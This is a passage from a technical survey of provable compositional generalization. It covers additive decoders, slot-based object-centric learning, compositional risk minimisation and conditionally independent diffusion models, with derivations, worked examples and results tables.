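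In *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (2024), Kartik Ahuja and Amin Mansouri prove that sequence models, including restricted versions of transformers and recurrent networks, can handle new combinations of tokens and longer sequences if their capacity is limited and the training data are diverse enough. Models with a more specific structure need less diverse data, much as an additive rule needs fewer known entries than a bilinear one.

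## Recovering unlabelled attributes from raw inputs

Most of the guarantees so far assume labelled attributes. But often a model receives only images and has to learn what varies between them. Researchers usually train an autoencoder for this, which consists of two networks. The encoder $\hat g$ turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, its code $\hat z$, and the decoder $\hat f$ turns the code back into an image. Training penalises the difference between the image and its reconstruction.

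An autoencoder can reconstruct every image perfectly even if its code does not contain the right attributes. Suppose the images show two balls at heights $z_1$ and $z_2$, each between 0 and 1. One autoencoder might store the two heights, and another might store their sum and difference. Both can reconstruct every image, but only the first code is safe to recombine. The sum is 2 when both balls are at the top, and the difference is 1 when the first ball is at the top and the second is at the bottom. Combining that sum with that difference gives heights of 1.5 and 0.5, and 1.5 is outside the range of possible heights.

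The hidden attributes are identifiable if the images and the assumptions rule out such alternatives, up to some stated ambiguities. Two ambiguities are usually harmless. Nothing in the images determines which ball comes first in the code, and a model may describe a ball's position in different units or along different axes. A model that generalises compositionally then has to meet two requirements:

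1. On the training support, each part of the code describes exactly one object.
2. This stays true for combinations that never occurred in training.

A decoder that reconstructs every training image correctly can still produce arbitrary images for other codes.

### Additive decoders

Lachapelle is the first author of a theorem that covers both requirements for the decoder. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, divide the hidden attributes into blocks, typically one per object, and assume that the image is a sum with one term per block:

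$$f(z)=\sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

Here $z_B$ contains the attributes of one block, and $f^{(B)}$ draws that object on an otherwise black canvas. This is the additive rule from the previous section, except that the model does not observe $z$.

The case of two balls shows how additivity can reveal the attributes. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the true heights, written as functions of the two numbers in the learned code. If the reconstruction is perfect, the learned decoder is $\hat f = f_1(v_1)+f_2(v_2)$. The learned decoder is additive too, so its mixed second derivative with respect to the two code numbers is zero:

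$$f_1''\,\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1+f_1'\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_1+f_2''\,\partial_1 v_2\,\partial_2 v_2+f_2'\,\partial_1\partial_2 v_2=0.$$

Each of $f_1'$, $f_1''$, $f_2'$ and $f_2''$ is a vector with one entry per pixel value. The theorem's main condition, sufficient nonlinearity, requires these vectors to be linearly independent, so all four coefficients, including $\partial_1 v_1\,\partial_2 v_1$, must be zero. At any given point, the height of the first ball therefore depends on only one of the two code numbers, which rules out the sum and difference. If $f$ were linear, the second derivatives would be zero and the sum and difference would remain possible.

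Larger blocks need more independent vectors. Two balls that move horizontally and vertically need ten vectors, so the image must have at least ten pixel values. Lachapelle and colleagues checked this independence condition numerically for simple images of two coloured balls.

The argument so far is local, so the first code number could still stand for one ball in part of the training support and for the other ball elsewhere. To exclude this, the theorem also requires that a path through the training support connect any two of its points, and that each $f^{(B)}$ produce different images for different attribute values. Each learned block decoder then produces the same images as one of the true ones, apart from constant images that cancel in the sum. This holds for every value that the block took in training, so adding the decoders' outputs gives the correct image for any combination of those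 values. Lachapelle and colleagues introduced the term "Cartesian-product extrapolation" for this.

The attributes may depend strongly on each other, and the training support may have almost any connected shape. But the attributes must vary continuously, so the theorem does not directly cover bird type and background in Waterbirds, which are discrete. It also excludes images with two indistinguishable objects, because swapping the objects changes the attributes without changing the image. Additive decoders also cannot represent one object hiding another.

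The experiments compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one, each with ten random initialisations, on images of two balls. In one dataset the balls moved only vertically, and no training image had both in the upper half. In the others they moved in two dimensions, without overlapping. The table shows how well the learned code predicted the true attributes, where 100 is perfect.

| Movement of the balls | Test images | Additive | Unrestricted |
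|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Like those in training | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Vertical | Both balls in the upper half | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Two dimensions, independent | Like those in training | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Two dimensions, dependent | Like those in training | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Only the additive decoder could draw both balls in the upper half. Reconstruction quality would not have revealed this difference, because both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors. The additive decoder's score fell when the researchers trained it on a support made of disconnected pieces, as the theory suggests it might.

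### Training the encoder on recombined objects

Recognising objects requires the encoder, but the result on additive decoders guarantees nothing about how the encoder handles new combinations. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, add a training objective that extends the guarantee to the encoder on new combinations. They call each block a slot.

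Their assumptions about the images are stricter than additivity. A small change to the scene must affect each pixel through at most one object, and the pixels of one object must share information, so that the object does not split into independent pieces. The training images must include every configuration of each object. Their support must also be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The L-shaped support in the experiment with vertically moving balls is not convex, so this theorem does not cover it.

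The new objective, the compositional consistency loss, works in four steps:

1. Encode two training images.
2. Build a new code $z'$ by taking each slot at random from one image or the other.
3. Decode $z'$ into an image.
4. Encode that image again and penalise any difference from $z'$.

As a formula, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cons}}=\mathbb E_{z'}\big\|\hat g(\hat f(z'))-z'\big\|^2.$$

An encoder may return the slots in a different order, so the method first matches them. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that the whole autoencoder generalises compositionally if the decoder is additive and meets the pixel condition on the training images, and both the reconstruction and consistency losses reach zero. Additivity is needed because the encoder learns from images the decoder generates. If the decoder rendered new combinations wrongly, the encoder would learn to infer slots from incorrect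 images.

They tested this on images of two sprites that never overlapped. Each sprite had a position, size, colour and shape, and the training images covered only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. The starting point was Slot Attention, a widely used model that learns to separate objects without labels. Its usual decoder is not additive, because it makes the objects compete for each pixel. The scores below are $R^2$ values on new combinations; on familiar ones, every version scored 0.99 on both measures.

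| Version of Slot Attention | Recovering the attributes | Reconstructing the image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| With an additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Also with the consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Also with a fixed starting point for the slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Making the decoder additive barely changed either score. Maps of the decoder's own errors showed that it now drew new combinations correctly, but the encoder was still giving it the wrong codes. Most of the improvement came with the consistency loss and, for reconstruction, with removing the random starting point. The table has no version that combines the consistency loss with the standard decoder, so it does not show how much of the gain required additivity.

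Random recombination is also harder to apply to ordinary scenes. If one slot holds the background, mixing slots from two images can produce a scene with two backgrounds or none.

### Letting objects interact

Real objects cast shadows and reflections on each other, which a model cannot represent if it draws each object separately and adds the drawings together. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, look for a weaker assumption that still lets a model separate objects. They propose that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, a car can move without changing the buildings around it, but its front and back halves must move together for it to remain a car.

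They measure complexity by derivatives of the true decoder. For two objects with one attribute each, the possible values of a single pixel are:

| Highest order of interaction | What the pixel can depend on |
|---|---|
| 0 | Only one of the objects at any given point |
| 1 | $a(z_1)+b(z_2)$ |
| 2 | $a(z_1)+b(z_2)+c\,z_1z_2$ |

Interactions between objects have order at most $n$ if every mixed derivative of order $n+1$ is zero. Order 1 is additivity, where the mixed second derivative is zero. At order 2, this derivative may be nonzero but must be constant, because all mixed third derivatives are zero.

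The assumption also requires that the attributes of any one object cannot be split into two sets that interact only up to order $n$. Otherwise, a model could treat the two sets as separate objects. For $n = 1$, this requirement plays a role similar to sufficient nonlinearity in the theorem on additive decoders.

Brady and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, the assumption gives both identification on the training support and correct behaviour on new combinations. They prove this for orders 0, 1 and 2 and conjecture that the same strategy works for higher orders. The proofs for orders 0 and 1 recover earlier results, including the one for additive decoders.

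Order 2 is consistent with the example of the two chemical elements, because the product term there was zero throughout training, so the data could not determine $c$. If both attributes vary together somewhere in training, even in a small region, the data there determine $c$, and the same value applies to new combinations because $c$ is assumed to be the same everywhere.

The theory suggests keeping the code as small as possible and discouraging interactions in the decoder. Brady and colleagues use a transformer in which each pixel draws information from the slots through attention weights, and they add a penalty when a pixel draws on more than one slot. This penalty only roughly implements the theory, because it pushes towards order 0 and does not target a particular higher order. On synthetic images of sprites and of rendered solids, the penalty made the transformer better at separating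 objects, and its results were comparable to those of models designed specifically for objects.

### Inverting a decoder or learning an encoder

All these constraints apply to the decoder, but the most successful vision models have no decoder and map images directly to representations. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) ask whether the encoder could be given equivalent constraints. They call a method generative if it finds an image's representation by inverting a decoder, and non-generative if it relies on an encoder that was not trained to invert a decoder on images like it. An ordinary autoencoder therefore counts as non-generative on new combinations.

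A decoder's constraints are easy to state because its inputs are the attributes themselves. For an additive decoder, the mixed second derivatives between blocks must be zero. A designer can build this constraint into the architecture or penalise violations, even for unseen combinations, because their codes rearrange known slots.

An encoder takes pixel values as input, but most lists of pixel values are not pictures of any scene. A correct encoder can output anything on those, so its derivatives can take almost any form. Brady and colleagues make this precise for images with at least $d^3$ pixel values, where $d$ is the number of hidden attributes. For any choice of second derivatives and almost any choice of first derivatives at a given image, some decoder that satisfies the assumptions has a correct encoder with exactly those derivatives at that image. A penalty on the encoder's derivatives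 alone would therefore have no incorrect pattern to target. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the result applies for up to 53 hidden attributes.

Some structure survives, but only in the directions in which real images vary. To enforce this structure for a penguin in a desert, a designer would have to know what such images look like and how they vary. A good decoder could supply this information, but an encoder trained without such images cannot.

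Choosing a suitable encoder architecture is difficult too. For example, the additive decoder $x_1=z_1+z_2^2$, $x_2=z_2$ has the inverse $z_1=x_1-x_2^2$, $z_2=x_2$. The sum of two additive decoders is always additive, but the sum of two such inverses may not be the inverse of any additive decoder. Brady and colleagues prove that, when there are as many pixel values as attributes, any family of encoders that contains the inverses of all additive decoders and all sums of its own members can approximate every continuous function. Restricting the encoder to such a family therefore does not usefully favour correct encoders. A family of neural networks of a fixed size does not contain all sums of its members, so the result gives a reason to expect difficulty with these networks but does not prove it.

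Inverting a decoder on an unfamiliar image takes extra work. One way is gradient search:

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\hat z}\big\|x-\hat f(\hat z)\big\|^2.$$

The search starts from the encoder's guess and adjusts the code over several hundred steps until the decoder's image matches the observed one. In the experiments, the search also favoured codes that a classifier could label confidently, to keep the slots close to familiar ones. The other method, generative replay, trains the encoder on decoded recombinations, as the compositional consistency loss does, but holds the decoder fixed.

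The tests used PUG, a set of photorealistic computer-generated images of animals. Brady and colleagues withheld combinations of animal and background, of animal and texture (such as a blue elephant), or of two animals. The table shows the percentage of images with unseen combinations for which a model labelled both animals and the background correctly. None of the networks in the table was pretrained, and all scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations.

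| Method | New animal and background | New animal and texture | New pair of animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised encoder with Slot Attention | 0.002 | 53.2 | 98.0 |
| Supervised encoder with a transformer | 0.008 | 64.8 | 95.9 |
| Autoencoder, using its encoder alone | 7.9 | 56.3 | 99.9 |
| Autoencoder after replay | 83.4 | – | – |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where replay raised accuracy from 7.9% to 83.4% without any new images. The near-zero supervised scores may understate what those networks learned, because a network that recognised both animals but inferred the background from them would get every image wrong. Adding gradient search to replay improved the results further. Search also clearly helped with textures, where replay was impossible because an animal and its texture share a slot.

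New pairs of animals were easy for every encoder. The animals in those images never overlapped, which Brady and colleagues suggest makes the encoder's task simpler. The split by pairs also left more training data, since it withheld 50% of the images and the split by background withheld 74%. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because the split by texture withheld only 37% and was still much harder than the split by pairs.

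On the split by background, a more flexible transformer decoder without the attention penalty still reached 78.5% after replay, so the explicit constraint accounts for only about five points of the improvement. A convolutional autoencoder whose code had no slots gained much less from search than the slot-based transformer did. Dividing the code into slots may therefore matter more than the exact form of the interactions, although the two autoencoders also differed in architecture.

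The strongest argument for encoders is that they may not need a guarantee, since a constraint that nobody can write down may still emerge from training on enough varied data. Brady and colleagues themselves found that encoders pretrained on large image collections, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, did well on the withheld backgrounds and textures, and that larger-scale pretraining generally helped more. The theorem gives someone who can download such an encoder little reason to build a decoder.

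Brady and colleagues answer that this success requires far more data, whereas children learn to see from much narrower experience. The success is also hard to interpret because nobody removed the withheld combinations from the pretraining data. Testing an encoder that has already seen penguins in unusual places is different from testing one trained from scratch. The pretrained encoders also differed in architecture and training objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale.

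Decoders also need more computation. A training step took about 55 milliseconds for the supervised encoder and 366 with a decoder. Search can take 750 steps of about 215 milliseconds each, or nearly three minutes, for each batch of 32 images. The theory covers only decoders with limited interactions between objects, so it does not rule out that encoders have an easier task in other settings.

### Reusable modules in reasoning traces

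Identifiability theory also applies to text. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* treats the written reasoning of a language model as the observed data and the choices behind it as the hidden attributes. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another, and others select a routing mechanism, which determines the earlier results that the next skill uses. The choices are discrete and form a hierarchy, with an overall strategy at the top and the words of the trace at the bottom.

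The theorem states that the distribution of traces determines the hidden choices and the links between them, up to a relabelling of the options. It has eight conditions, of which these carry most of the argument:

- **A cue for each choice:** some observed part of the trace connects to that hidden choice alone and has more possible values than the choice has options.
- **Visible consequences:** different options lead to different patterns elsewhere in the trace.
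- **No twins:** no two hidden choices have exactly the same connections.
- **No coincidences:** every statistical regularity of the relevant kinds comes from the structure of the hierarchy.

The proof works by finding bottlenecks. Suppose a cue has five possible values and affects the rest of the trace only through a hidden choice with two options. A table of how often each cue value occurs with each continuation then has five rows, but every row is a mixture of the same two patterns. This shows that a hidden choice exists and how many options it has. Once the lowest level of choices is known, the same argument applies to the level above.

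As with images, identifying the parts is not enough to generalise to new problems. A second theorem covers this case and, like Li's condition for multi-step tasks, requires every local connection between modules to have occurred somewhere in training. For example, if a problem feeds an earlier result into a substitution, training must have included that connection, though not necessarily in the same overall solution.

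The paper uses this theory to explain why language models often reason better after two stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, which may show only some of the valid ways to solve each problem. Even unlimited examples of this kind are not enough to determine whether the other ways are valid. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded when its own attempts reach correct final answers. Suppose a useful step appears in 10% of attempts, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with it and 20% without it. Then 25% of the successful attempts contain the step, so rewarding success makes it more common. Reinforcement learning cannot have this effect if the step never appears in the model's attempts.

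The main tests used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on sequences built from 24 string operations with ten routing mechanisms. After fine-tuning on sequences of three operations, the model solved 4.8% of new sequences of four. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on sequences of three raised it to 42.6%. Sequences of three are also closer in length to the test sequences, which may explain part of the advantage.

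Another experiment removed eight operations from the reinforcement learning stage. Adding them back as isolated examples barely improved accuracy on longer sequences, but adding back sequences that contained them restored much of the lost accuracy. This fits the requirement that modules must have appeared together in training. Leaving four operations out of the fine-tuning stage lowered accuracy on unseen sequences of three from 55% to 36%, even though reinforcement learning included those operations. Accuracy on familiar sequences barely changed.

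These results agree with the theory but do not test its central claim, because they measure correct answers, and a model could improve without recovering the modules the theorem describes. The experiments also count a sequence as new if that exact arrangement was absent from training, so some test sequences may compute the same function as a training sequence. Evidence from ordinary reasoning is weaker. On 643 mathematics problems, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 used a wider variety of two- and three-step skill combinations than Qwen3-4B did. One would expect greater variety from reusable modules, but a model that simply explores more would show it too.

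## Compositional risk minimisation and factored generative models

An additive decoder produces exactly one image for each setting of the attributes, by adding separate images together. One image per setting is too few for a label such as "waterbird on land", which covers many species, poses and forests. Addition also fails for the shape, size and colour of a single object, which do not add up pixel by pixel. Mahajan and colleagues apply the additive rule to the logarithm of the image's probability instead of the image itself. This gives them a guarantee for classifiers trained with labelled attributes, and a training method called compositional risk minimisation (CRM).

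### Additive energies

An additive energy distribution has the form

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{1}{K(z)}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{m}E_i(x,z_i)\Big).$$

Each energy function $E_i$ measures how badly the whole image fits one attribute value. An image is probable only if its total energy is low, so it has to fit all the values at once. For example, a picture of a waterbird on land must be plausible as a picture of both a waterbird and a land background. The normalising constant $K(z)$, or partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Researchers had already used sums of energies to combine attributes in image generators, and CRM applies the idea to classification.

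The energy functions can be almost anything, so a single group can correspond to a rich distribution of inputs. The additive form excludes only energy terms that depend on two attributes jointly. When different attributes control separate sets of pixels, as bird and background nearly do in Waterbirds, both an additive decoder and additive energies can describe the images. Additive energies also make sense for text. One energy function can measure whether a comment is toxic and another whether it mentions a particular religion, even though the comment itself can't be written as a sum of two parts.

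For Waterbirds without waterbirds on land, the assumption implies that

$$p(x\mid\text{waterbird, land})\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid\text{landbird, land})\;p(x\mid\text{waterbird, water})}{p(x\mid\text{landbird, water})}.$$

This is the multiplicative rule for filling in a table, applied to each image separately and then rescaled.

Suppose an "image" records only whether one feature is present. The feature occurs in 50% of landbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on land and 80% of waterbirds on water, so the odds are 1, 4 and 4. If energies are additive, the odds for waterbirds on land are $4\times4/1=16$, or a probability of 94%. Adding and subtracting the probabilities themselves would give $80+80-50=110\%$. Assuming additive energies is therefore different from assuming, as some earlier work on distribution shift does, that the test distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions.

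### From the seen groups to the missing one

To find out which groups the training data determine, Mahajan and colleagues write each group as a one-hot code, a list with a 1 for every attribute value that is present and a 0 for every other value. With the values in the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, the code $\sigma$ for a waterbird on land is $(1,0,0,1)$. It is a weighted sum of the codes of the three seen groups:

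$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, land}}=(+1)\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, land}}+(-1)\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, water}}+(+1)\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, water}}.$$

The discrete affine hull of the training groups contains every group whose code can be written in this way, with weights that sum to one:

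$$\mathrm{DAff}(\mathcal Z^{\text{train}})=\Big\{z:\ \sigma(z)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\sigma(z^{(k)}),\ \sum_k\alpha_k=1\Big\}.$$

Here the $z^{(k)}$ are the training groups. A model with additive energies that matches the true distribution for every training group also matches it for every group in the hull. The proof has three steps.

1. Collect the energies of all attribute values in one list $E(x)$, so that the total energy of group $z$ is the inner product $F_z(x)=\langle\sigma(z),E(x)\rangle$. Let $\hat F_z$ and $\hat K$ be the model's total energies and normalising constants. Because the model is right on each seen group, taking logarithms gives

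$$\hat F_z(x)=F_z(x)+C(z),\qquad C(z)=\log\frac{K(z)}{\hat K(z)}.$$

2. Combine these equations with the weights $+1$, $-1$ and $+1$. The codes add up to the code of the missing group, so the model's energy for a waterbird on land equals the true energy plus

$$C(\text{landbird, land})-C(\text{landbird, water})+C(\text{waterbird, water}).$$

3. This extra amount is the same for every image, so it multiplies all the unnormalised probabilities by the same factor. Rescaling them to add up to one removes the factor, and the model's distribution for the missing group is exactly right.

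The weights can take values other than $+1$ and $-1$. With three attributes that each take the value 0 or 1, the groups 000, 011, 101 and 110 determine all eight groups. For example, the code of 111 is half the sum of the codes of 011, 101 and 110, minus half the code of 000. With two attributes, the hull contains every combination exactly when the graph of seen pairs is connected, which is the same condition as for additive functions.

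### Outside the hull

The hull adds nothing if two attributes are perfectly correlated. Suppose a model trains only on yellow apples and green bananas. With the order apple, banana, yellow, green, their codes are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$, and weights that sum to one can only produce

$$(\alpha,\;1-\alpha,\;\alpha,\;1-\alpha).$$

A green apple has the code $(1,0,0,1)$, which would require $\alpha$ to be both 1 and 0. Each attribute value occurs in training, but the additive form gives no information about either missing combination.

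No other analysis of the same data could do better without a further assumption. We can add any bounded function $a(x)$ of the image to the energy for "apple" and subtract it from the energy for "yellow". The two changes cancel for yellow apples, and neither affects green bananas. The energy of a green apple changes by $a(x)$, so unless $a(x)$ is constant, the distribution of green apples changes while the fit to the training data stays perfect.

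Mahajan and colleagues prove this impossibility for two attributes, but it holds for any number of attributes. If a group lies outside the hull, some vector $v$ has zero inner product with every training code but not with that group's code. Adding $a(x)\,v$ to the energies then changes the missing group's distribution and leaves all the training distributions unchanged.

### How many groups are enough

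The hull can grow much faster than the set of training groups. Suppose there are $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, and the training groups are a random draw, with replacement, from all $d^m$ combinations. Mahajan and colleagues show that the hull contains every combination with probability above $1-1/c$ if the number of draws is at least

$$2c\,(md+d\log d).$$

For five attributes with ten values each and $c=10$, this is about 1,460 draws from 100,000 combinations, for a success probability above 90%. The theorem assumes that $d$ is large, and ten may not be large enough. A version in the paper's appendix includes a term that the simpler formula omits, and gives about 1,660 draws.

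The proof counts the dimensions of the hull, which must reach $m(d-1)$ for the hull to contain every combination. Each draw that falls outside the current hull adds one dimension. While the hull contains no more than half the combinations, a new draw has at least an even chance of falling outside it, so adding a dimension takes at most two draws on average. Later dimensions take longer to add, but with $k$ still missing the average wait is at most $2d/k$ draws. In the example, the average total is at most about 160 draws, although 46 well-chosen groups would be enough. The factor $c$ comes from Markov's inequality, which turns an average into a bound on a probability and often overstates the number of draws needed.

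In real datasets, however, combinations are seldom missing at random. They are missing because they rarely occur or because nobody collected them, and they may be the ones that would have connected the rest. The count also refers to groups, and each group needs enough images for a model to learn its distribution.

### Training a classifier instead of a density

One could learn $p(x\mid z)$ for the seen groups, extend it to the hull, and classify with Bayes' rule. The obstacle is the constant $K(z)$, an integral over all possible images whose effect on the model's parameters would have to be estimated at every training step. CRM trains a classifier for the whole group instead:

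1. Estimate the training prior $\hat p(z)$, the proportion of each group in the training data.

2. Train an additive energy classifier on the seen groups. It has a learned energy for each attribute value, which together give the total energy $\hat F_z(x)$, and a learned bias $\hat B(z)$ for each seen group. The classifier computes a weight for each seen group and divides it by the sum of the weights:

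$$w_z(x)=\hat p(z)\,e^{-\hat F_z(x)-\hat B(z)},\qquad \hat p(z\mid x)=\frac{w_z(x)}{\sum_{z'\text{ seen}}w_{z'}(x)}.$$

3. For every group that may occur at test time, seen or unseen, calculate an extrapolated bias from the $n$ training images $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(n)}$:

$$B^\star(z)=\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{-\hat F_z(x^{(k)})}}{\sum_{z'\text{ seen}}w_{z'}(x^{(k)})}\Big).$$

4. To classify a new image, use the same energies with $B^\star$ in place of $\hat B$ and a test prior $\hat q(z)$ in place of $\hat p(z)$. Divide by the sum over all test groups.

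5. To predict only the bird, add the probabilities of the groups that contain the same bird.

The second step is ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss. In the experiments, a pretrained network followed by one linear layer computes the energies. The layer has one output per attribute value, so five attributes with ten values each need 50 outputs, whereas one output per combination would require 100,000.

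The formula for $B^\star$ estimates $\log K(z)$. The integral that defines $K(z)$ equals the average of $\exp(-\text{energy})/p(x)$ over images drawn from the training distribution $p(x)$. The denominator in the formula is $p(x)$, written as a sum over the seen groups. A classifier can determine the energies only up to a group-independent function of the image, but this function appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

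The bias must be calculated separately because $\log K(z)$ is usually not additive, even when the energies are. In the single-feature example, if the absence of the feature has zero energy, $K$ is one plus the odds, which is 2, 5 and 5 for the seen groups and 17 for waterbirds on land. Applying the $+1,-1,+1$ rule to $\log K$ would give $K=5\times5/2=12.5$ instead of 17. CRM's worst-group accuracy fell on all six datasets that Mahajan and colleagues tried when they skipped this calculation and used the learned bias.

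CRM's output equals the true test probabilities $q(z\mid x)$ if the second-step classifier is exactly right for every image, the test groups lie in the hull, and the test prior is correct.

### The four Gaussians again

The four Gaussian groups of the earlier example, where $(-1,-1)$ is missing from training, have additive energies, since

$$\tfrac12\|x-(z_1,z_2)\|^2+1=\tfrac14\|x-(2z_1,0)\|^2+\tfrac14\|x-(0,2z_2)\|^2.$$

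The hull's weights also recover the missing centre: $(-1,1)+(1,-1)-(1,1)=(-1,-1)$.

Apart from terms that all groups share, the negative energy is $z_1x_1+z_2x_2$. Training on three groups is enough to learn both terms, because comparing $(+1,+1)$ with $(-1,+1)$ determines the first and comparing $(+1,+1)$ with $(+1,-1)$ determines the second. By symmetry all four normalising constants are equal, so the extrapolated bias for the missing group is the same as for the others. At the point $(-1,-1)$, the two stages of CRM then give these probabilities:

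| Group | Negative energy | With the training prior | With a uniform test prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(+1,+1)$ | −2 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
| $(-1,+1)$ | 0 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| $(+1,-1)$ | 0 | 46.8% | 10.5% |
| $(-1,-1)$ | 2 | 0% | 77.6% |

The missing group has the highest negative energy even before the prior changes. Its probability is zero in the third column only because its training prior is zero. With the uniform prior, the probabilities in the rows with $z_1=-1$ add up to the correct 88%, so CRM gets both attributes right. In Mahajan and colleagues' finite-sample simulations, CRM learned nearly the ideal decision regions, whereas separate standard classifiers for the two attributes failed on the missing group.

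### What the guarantee needs

CRM needs training images labelled with every attribute, which Mahajan and colleagues name as a key limitation. They suggest inferring unlabelled attributes first, as some methods for subpopulation shift do, but have not combined this with CRM.

The additive form must also be correct, and it can fail for real birds. Suppose legs are visible in 90% of photographs of landbirds, on either background, but in only 5% of photographs of waterbirds on water. The rule then predicts visible legs in 5% of photographs of waterbirds on land, because changing the background made no difference for landbirds. But a duck's legs are nearly always visible on land. The classifier would treat visible legs as strong evidence against the correct group, and data from the three seen groups would not reveal the mistake.

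A perfectly fitted classifier is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. The theorem requires correct probabilities for every possible input, including images that look like waterbirds on land, which training hardly covers. In the Gaussian example the groups overlap, and training points are almost a quarter as dense at the centre of the missing group as at $(1,1)$. If the centres were at $\pm4$ instead of $\pm1$, that density would be about 40 trillion times lower than at $(4,4)$. A classifier with linear energies would still extrapolate correctly, but a flexible network could output almost anything there without increasing its training loss. Photographs are closer to the $\pm4$ case. The additive form determines how to combine the energies for a new image, but it does not ensure that the network computes those energies correctly.

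Finally, CRM requires an estimate of how common each group will be at test time. Without this information, Mahajan and colleagues assume that all groups are equally common. This assumption can change the predicted probabilities a great deal when groups overlap. If the missing Gaussian made up only 1% of the test points and the others 33% each, the correct probability of the missing group at its own centre would be 9.5%, not the 77.6% obtained with equal frequencies.

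### Diffusion models with independent attributes

CRM can classify an image from the missing group but cannot draw one. Diffusion models can draw images, because they learn to remove noise and can therefore turn pure noise into an image in many small steps. In doing so they learn the score, $s(x,z)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid z)$, which is the direction of change in the pixels that raises the probability fastest. With additive energies, the score is

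$$s(x,z)=-\sum_i\nabla_xE_i(x,z_i).$$

The normalising constant disappears because it does not depend on the image, so the score of a missing group is the weighted sum of the scores of the seen groups.

A common way to combine two attributes in a diffusion model uses scores for one attribute at a time:

$$s(x,z_1,z_2)=s(x,z_1)+s(x,z_2)-s(x).$$

Here $s(x,z_1)$ is the score when only the first attribute is specified, and $s(x)$ is the score when neither is. The formula is correct if the attributes are independent given the image, meaning that $p(z_1,z_2\mid x)=p(z_1\mid x)\,p(z_2\mid x)$.

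*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows that standard diffusion models violate this condition and explains why a missing group makes the violation worse. A model trained on Waterbirds without waterbirds on land learns a score for "waterbird" that also pulls the background towards water, because all the waterbirds in its training data are on water. In the example with four Gaussians, the score for $z_1=-1$ is learned only from the group $(-1,1)$, and the score for $z_2=-1$ only from $(1,-1)$. Combining these scores produces points roughly between the two groups instead of around the missing group, $(-1,-1)$.

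CoInD adds a penalty to the usual diffusion loss. For each training image, it picks two attributes at random and penalises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}=\mathbb E\,\big\|s_\theta(x,z_j,z_k)-s_\theta(x,z_j)-s_\theta(x,z_k)+s_\theta(x)\big\|^2.$$

The total loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{score}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{CI}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Gaudi and colleagues derive this loss from an upper bound on the distance between the true distribution and one built from single attributes. Checking one pair of attributes at a time keeps the amount of computation from growing with the number of attributes.

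#### The link to additive energies

By Bayes' rule, independence of the attributes given the image implies

$$p(x\mid z)=\frac{p(x)}{p(z)}\prod_{i=1}^{m}p(z_i\mid x).$$

This is an additive energy distribution with $K(z)=p(z)$ and

$$E_i(x,z_i)=-\log p(z_i\mid x)-\tfrac1m\log p(x).$$

The converse needs more. For any additive energy distribution,

$$p(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_iE_i(x,z_i)+\log p(z)-\log K(z)\Big).$$

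If every combination has non-zero probability, this splits into one factor per attribute only when $\log p(z)-\log K(z)$ is a sum of one term per attribute. CoInD assumes that the attributes vary independently in the world and are correlated only in the training data. Under that assumption $\log p(z)$ is additive, so the split also requires $\log K(z)$ to be additive.

CoInD's assumption is therefore stricter than CRM's. The four Gaussians satisfy it when all groups are equally common, because their normalising constants are equal. At $(-1,-1)$, each attribute is $-1$ with probability 88.1%, and squaring this gives the 77.6% in the table. The single-feature example does not satisfy the assumption, because $2\times17$ does not equal $5\times5$.

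The same link shows what the penalty can achieve. If it were zero on the three seen groups of Waterbirds, their equations would combine to give

$$s(\text{waterbird})+s(\text{land})-s(\varnothing)=s(\text{landbird, land})-s(\text{landbird, water})+s(\text{waterbird, water}),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that no attribute is specified and the image $x$ is left out for brevity. This is the hull's $+1,-1,+1$ rule for scores. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge Leads to High Utility Synthetic Data*, derive it for the Gaussian example and obtain the correct missing centre.

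In practice, the two parts of the loss conflict when a group is missing from the training data. The usual diffusion loss also trains the scores for single attributes, and it pushes the "waterbird" score towards the waterbirds on water in the training data, while the penalty pushes it away from them. The outcome depends on $\lambda$, and Gaudi and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee correct results on new combinations.

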